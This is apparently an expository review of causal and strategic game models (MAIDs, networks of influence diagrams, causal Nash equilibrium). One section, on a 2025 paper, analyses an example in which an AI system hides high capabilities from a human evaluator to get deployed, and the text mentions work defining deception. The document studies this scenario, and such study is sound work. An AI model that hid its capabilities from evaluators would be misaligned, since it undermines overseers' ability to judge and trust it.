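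Robot 2's patrol obstructs robot 1 half the time, but under a related definition of intent, robot 2 doesn't intend the obstruction. It patrols to keep the warehouse in good repair. If it could do that without patrolling, it would have no reason to patrol, whether or not robot 1 was obstructed.

Fox lists deception as another application of models that combine causal and strategic reasoning. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues had used structural causal games to define deception in 2023.

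## When agents do not play a Nash equilibrium

An analyst who expects agents to play a Nash equilibrium usually assumes that they share a correct model of the game, hold correct beliefs about each other's policies, optimise fully and, if there are several equilibria, settle on the same one. Gal and Pfeffer (2008) list similar assumptions in *Networks of Influence Diagrams* and argue that they are hard to justify in open settings such as online auctions, where people compete with programs from many designers.

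When agents have wrong beliefs about each other's policies, an observation that would be worthless in equilibrium can be valuable. Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each move with probability one third, so past moves carry no useful information. But a player who wrongly expects the rival to randomise evenly also expects the same payoff from every move, and so may always play rock. A rival who notices this from past moves can win every later round by playing paper.

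Imperfect optimisation can reverse the sign of an incentive. In the card game, openly seeing the card lowers player 1's payoff by 1, because player 2 starts copying player 1. Suppose player 2 reacts imperfectly and still contradicts player 1 with probability c. A truthful player 1 then gets 2(1 − c) + 6c, compared with 3 without seeing the card, so seeing it changes the payoff by 4c − 1, which is positive if c is above 1/4.

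Negative results can fail too. In the entry game, the mechanised graph implies that a subsidy for the incumbent cannot affect the entrant's payoff. Suppose the tax is in place, so the entrant should stay out. If the entrant instead enters any market where the incumbent's profits look high, the subsidy can cause it to enter, which lowers its payoff by 1.

If agents do not settle on the same equilibrium, their payoffs can fall outside the range of equilibrium payoffs. In the job market game, the worker might always attend university, expecting the firm to insist on a degree, while the firm expects no graduates and plans to reject any. The worker then gets −3/2 on average, which is below the lowest equilibrium payoff of 7/2.

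### Agents with different models of each other

A network of influence diagrams (NID) represents what agents believe about each other's reasoning. Each node of the network, called a block, is a MAID. One block can stand for reality and others for models that agents hold. Extra chance variables give one agent's probability that another uses a particular block to make a decision. A block can also replace a decision with a fixed rule to represent an agent acting out of habit.

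For example, suppose the firm in the job market game believes that a lottery decides who attends university, and so hires everyone. The worker thinks there is a 30% chance that the firm hires only graduates, and otherwise expects it to hire everyone. Either type of worker then expects a payoff of 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 from not attending. A hard worker expects 4 from attending and a lazy worker expects 3, so only hard workers attend.

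Neither policy is a best reply to the other. A hard worker who knew the firm's policy would skip university and get 5 instead of 4. A firm that knew the worker's policy would reject non-graduates, raising its payoff from 1/2 to 3/2. Hard workers give up 1 to influence hiring, although education has no effect on it under these policies.

Gal and Pfeffer's solution concept gives two policies for each decision, the agent's best response given its beliefs and the policy it actually follows. These differ if the agent sometimes follows another block, such as one that describes a habit. Incentives concern the best response, but predicting behaviour requires the actual policy.

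Any NID can be turned into an ordinary MAID, so tests such as s-reachability still apply. However, the resulting graph represents both the world and the agents' beliefs about it, and a path may run through a false belief.

Gal and Pfeffer tested the approach on rock-paper-scissors. Their program predicted a rival's next move from past play and estimated how many steps ahead the rival was reasoning. If past play suggests rock, a simple rival plays rock and the program should play paper. A rival that anticipates paper plays scissors, so the program should play rock, and so on.

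The program beat all ten top entrants from an earlier competition, playing ten matches of 3,000 rounds against each. Gal and Pfeffer had limited the entrants to the last 100 rounds of history and stopped the strongest one from returning to equilibrium play when it was losing. The second change matters because a player that sticks to the equilibrium breaks even on average against any opponent, however well that opponent models it.

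### An incentive to hide a capability

*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) extends MAIDs to agents that disagree about the game itself. In the paper's example, an AI system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise. It reports high or low capabilities, and a human decides whether to deploy it. The AI's payoff is 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not.

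The human is testing the AI's honesty and sees both its capabilities and its report. The AI wrongly believes that the human is testing for dangerous capabilities and sees only the report. The human gets 0 for not deploying the AI and the payoff shown in the table for deploying it.

| Capabilities and report | Actual game | Game the AI believes in |
|---|---|---|
| Low, reported as low | 1 | 1 |
| Low, reported as high | −5 | 1 |
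| High, reported as high | 1 | −5 |
| High, reported as low | −5 | −5 |

In the actual game, the human deploys the AI only if its report is true, so a highly capable AI would lose 2 by hiding its capabilities. In the game the AI believes it is playing, there is an equilibrium in which the human deploys it only if it reports low capabilities, so hiding high capabilities gains it 2. Acting on this belief, the AI always reports low capabilities. It expects a payoff of 1 but gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, and the human gets 0.9 instead of the 1 it would get from honest reports.

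The formal incentives also differ between the actual game and the AI's model of it. Against the human's actual policy, every best reply makes the report depend on the AI's capabilities, and observing them is worth 0.2 to the AI. In the AI's model, always reporting low capabilities is optimal, so the observation is worth nothing. An evaluator who analysed only the actual game would wrongly predict honest reports.

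An incomplete information MAID (II-MAID) represents this with a set of subjective MAIDs, one of which is true. Each consists of an ordinary MAID and, for every agent, a probability distribution over the whole set. Because subjective MAIDs contain beliefs about each other, two are enough here to describe beliefs about beliefs to any depth. Call the true one S1 and the other S2. In S1, the human is certain that S1 is true and the AI is certain that S2 is true. In S2, both are certain that S2 is true.

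Many models of games with uncertainty assume a common prior, which means that agents' beliefs differ only because they have observed different things. No common prior fits this example. The AI gives the actual game zero probability in both subjective MAIDs, so a common prior would have to do the same, but the human is certain of the actual game. (Foxabbott and colleagues write that NIDs assume a common prior, although Gal and Pfeffer explicitly allow agents to do without one.)

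Every finite II-MAID in which all agents have perfect recall has a Nash equilibrium, but Foxabbott and colleagues consider it a poor prediction of how agents will behave. Suppose an AI believes in a game that a human gives zero probability. The human's policy must still cover that game, but any behaviour in it counts as optimal for the human, even deploying the AI at random. The AI may then have to expect random behaviour from a human it believes to be rational.

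Their alternative cuts off the chain of beliefs at a finite depth and works upwards:

1. The AI supposes that the human expects truthful reports. Such a human would deploy it only if it reported low capabilities.
2. The AI's best reply is always to report low capabilities.
3. The actual human foresees this and deploys the AI only if the report is true.

At each step, one agent chooses while the other agents' policies are fixed. The single-agent tests for response and instrumental control incentives therefore apply, as long as the analyst uses the diagram that matches that agent's beliefs.

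However, the result depends on the starting assumption. If the AI thought that the human would ignore its report, it would expect the human to always deploy it, since deployment is worth 0.9 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.4 to the human on average. The AI would then gain nothing by hiding its capabilities. This outcome is also an equilibrium of the game the AI believes it is playing, so even a correct description of an agent's model of the game may not determine its incentives.

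### Instinct as information

Researchers at Columbia University's Causal Artificial Intelligence Laboratory have changed what agents can do instead of what they believe. Maiti, Jain and Bareinboim, in *Counterfactual Rationality*, distinguish three kinds of action:

- A natural action is what the agent does by instinct, for reasons it may not know.
- An interventional action is a deliberate choice that ignores instinct. Ordinary game theory considers only this kind.
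- A counterfactual action takes instinct into account. The agent notices what it was about to do, then decides whether to do that or something else.

In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner's circumstances, such as the quality of the defence lawyer, are favourable with probability 0.4. These circumstances affect both instincts and payoffs, but neither prisoner can observe them. Reliable instincts lead a prisoner to cooperate in favourable circumstances and defect in adverse ones, while reversed instincts lead to the opposite choices. The table shows each prisoner's expected payoff if both use the same policy.

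| Policy of both prisoners | Reliable instincts | Reversed instincts |
|---|---|---|
| Follow instinct | 0 | −2.4 |
| Always cooperate | −1 | −1 |
| Always defect | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Do the opposite of instinct | −2.4 | 0 |

Ordinary game theory treats the two cases as the same game and predicts that both prisoners defect. If they can use their instincts, both cases have an equilibrium with a payoff of 0.

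An influence diagram can represent this by including the instinct as a chance variable that the agent observes:

circumstances → instinct → decision → utility ← circumstances.

A natural policy copies the instinct, an interventional policy ignores it, and a counterfactual policy can use it in any way. The benefit of counterfactual actions is therefore the value of observing one's own instinct. For example, if instincts are reversed and the other prisoner always defects, a prisoner can raise their payoff from −1.9 to 0 by doing the opposite of their instinct.

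Maiti and colleagues argue that Hammond and colleagues' causal games can't represent natural actions, partly because a default action based on unobserved circumstances would give the agent access to those circumstances. But in the diagram above, the agent observes only the instinct, which it must observe anyway to take a counterfactual action.

### Choosing which kind of action to use

Like any extra information, access to instinct can't hurt an agent if the others' policies stay fixed, but it can if they react.

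In one of Maiti and colleagues' examples, when player 1 can't take counterfactual actions, player 2 follows instinct in equilibrium, player 1 doesn't, and both get 0. Once player 1 can take counterfactual actions, doing the opposite of instinct is best for player 1 whatever player 2 does. Player 2 would then get −2 by following instinct and −1 by ignoring it, so player 2 ignores it and both get −1. If player 2 had kept the old policy, player 1 would have gained 2.

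Maiti and colleagues call an agent counterfactually rational if it chooses both which kinds of action to consider and which action to take, and expects others to do the same. Their solution concept, Causal Nash Equilibrium, has two stages:

1. In a layer selection game, each agent chooses a class of policies: natural, interventional, either of these, or counterfactual. The payoffs come from a Nash equilibrium of the original game restricted to the chosen classes.
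2. The agents play a Nash equilibrium of the original game, using only the classes they chose in the first stage.

In the example, player 1 gives up counterfactual actions and both players get 0. This works only if player 2 knows about that choice and player 1 can't reverse it.

The dominance theorem applies when the layer selection game has an equilibrium without randomisation. In the corresponding Causal Nash Equilibrium, no agent can gain by switching to another class of policies while the others keep theirs. This follows almost directly from the definition of Nash equilibrium. Everyone could still do better with fewer options, as they would in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma if nobody could defect. If a restricted game has several equilibria, the first-stage payoffs also depend on which one the analyst selects.

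Causal Nash Equilibrium extends the Nash assumption to agents' choice of how to reason, so it still assumes that agents optimise and correctly predict each other's policies.

### Sequential Causal Games

*Sequential Causal Games* (Maiti and Bareinboim, 2026) extends the framework to several steps. A game consists of a structural causal model with action and reward variables for each agent, the class of policies open to each agent, and functions that convert outcomes into rewards. At each step, a counterfactual policy can use the agent's current instinct as well as its observations. The dominance theorem holds under the same condition as before.

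In one experiment with a three-card version of poker, some players could use an intuition about the opponent's card, based on body language, that was right 80% of the time. They beat players who followed the classical equilibrium and couldn't use this intuition. The experiment thus measured the value of an extra signal. In a MAID, a classical player would get the same advantage from an information link between the opponent's body language and the player's decision.

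Another experiment used a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When instincts were reliable, a tit-for-tat player, who copies the other's previous move, averaged −3.56 per round, while an opponent who followed instinct averaged −0.08. Circumstances are independent between rounds, so a copied move carries no information about the current circumstances.

Maiti and Bareinboim claim that their framework strictly generalises MAIDs, but their theorems cover only game trees and Markov games, in which the agents' joint actions move the system from one state to another. They also prove that two causal games can give the same payoffs for all deliberate policies but different payoffs when agents act on instinct. A MAID can distinguish between these games if it includes the instincts as chance variables, but not if it leaves them out.

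The paper also offers no incentive criteria. Graphical criteria rely on some arrows being absent from the diagram, and the paper's conversion from game trees loses this information by making every reward depend on a single variable for the final outcome.

### A negative result for leaders and followers

In *Sequential Causal Normal Form Games*, a paper for the AAAI 2026 conference, Thumm (2025) applied the three kinds of action to games in which a leader moves before a follower. The leader chooses both a kind of action and the action itself, and the follower plays its best reply. Thumm compared the players' total payoff with their total in the classical solution, where they choose only deliberate actions.

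The experiments covered 50 randomly generated games and 50 designed to favour instinct, such as coordination games and a prisoner's dilemma with cooperative instincts. The total payoff equalled the classical payoff in all 100 games. Leaders chose to act on instinct in 96% of cases, but their actions were the same as under deliberation. Costs and compliance also did not differ in a simulation of 240 procurement contracts.

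Thumm explains that followers react to the leader's action, not to how the leader chose it. Good instincts lead to the same action as deliberation, and the leader ignores poor ones. Thumm concludes that Nash equilibrium is incompatible with any advantage from causal reasoning.

That conclusion is too broad. In Maiti and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, both players play best replies, and using instinct raises their equilibrium payoff from −1.9 to 0. Their instincts carry information that the players can't get from deliberation alone, and Thumm's explanation leaves out this possibility.

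A follower's best decision can also depend on how the leader decided. In the job market game, the firm should reject non-graduates if only hard workers choose to attend university, but hire them if a lottery decides who attends.

Moving in sequence also removes some coordination problems that a shared instinct might have solved. In one of Thumm's examples, two players each choose one of three actions. If they choose the same action, both get 15, 10 or 5, depending on the action, and if their choices differ, they get nothing. If they moved at the same time, a shared instinct could help them coordinate on the best action. When the leader moves first, it can choose that action, and the follower will match it.

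### Nash equilibrium as a baseline for trained AI systems

Thumm argues that agents based on language models need a different theory, because their training data and prompts shape their behaviour in ways that don't fit rational choice. The suggested alternatives include models of learning, agents that accept any action that is good enough, and quantal response equilibrium. But Thumm tested no language models, and neither did Foxabbott and colleagues or Maiti and Bareinboim. Their work gives reasons to doubt that these agents play a Nash equilibrium, but doesn't measure how far the agents' behaviour departs from one.

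Experiments with much simpler learners provide some evidence for the assumption. Maiti and colleagues trained two agents on the prisoner's dilemma with reversed instincts, with each agent learning only from its own rewards. Every 20,000 steps, one agent gained access to another kind of action. The payoffs changed as the equilibrium analysis predicted, and both agents ended up with payoffs of about 0. However, each agent had at most four pure policies and plenty of time to adapt.

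Nash equilibrium is useful in practice because an analyst can compute it before there is any behaviour to observe. It also identifies where further training may change a system. If agents are not in equilibrium, at least one could get more reward with a different policy, and training may find that policy. But training may not reach an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, agents that always play the best reply to the other's last move never stop switching moves.

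If the systems won't be retrained before a change takes effect, their measured policies are a better starting point. A frozen policy can still react to a change that shows up in its inputs, but it may not react optimally. An analyst can measure its reactions directly and then apply the single-agent tests to the other agents, treating the measured policy as part of their environment.

Systems that continue to learn are harder to predict. Hammond and colleagues' rationality relations let an analyst replace best responses with a rule fitted to observed behaviour. But the fitted rule may not hold if the game changes, for the same reason that an entrant's past behaviour may not predict its response to a new tax. The soundness results that assume best responses would also need new proofs.

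It therefore makes sense to compute the Nash result first, then work out how large a departure from it would change the conclusion. In the card game, the analyst only needs to know whether the probability that player 2 contradicts a player who can see the card would still be above one quarter.
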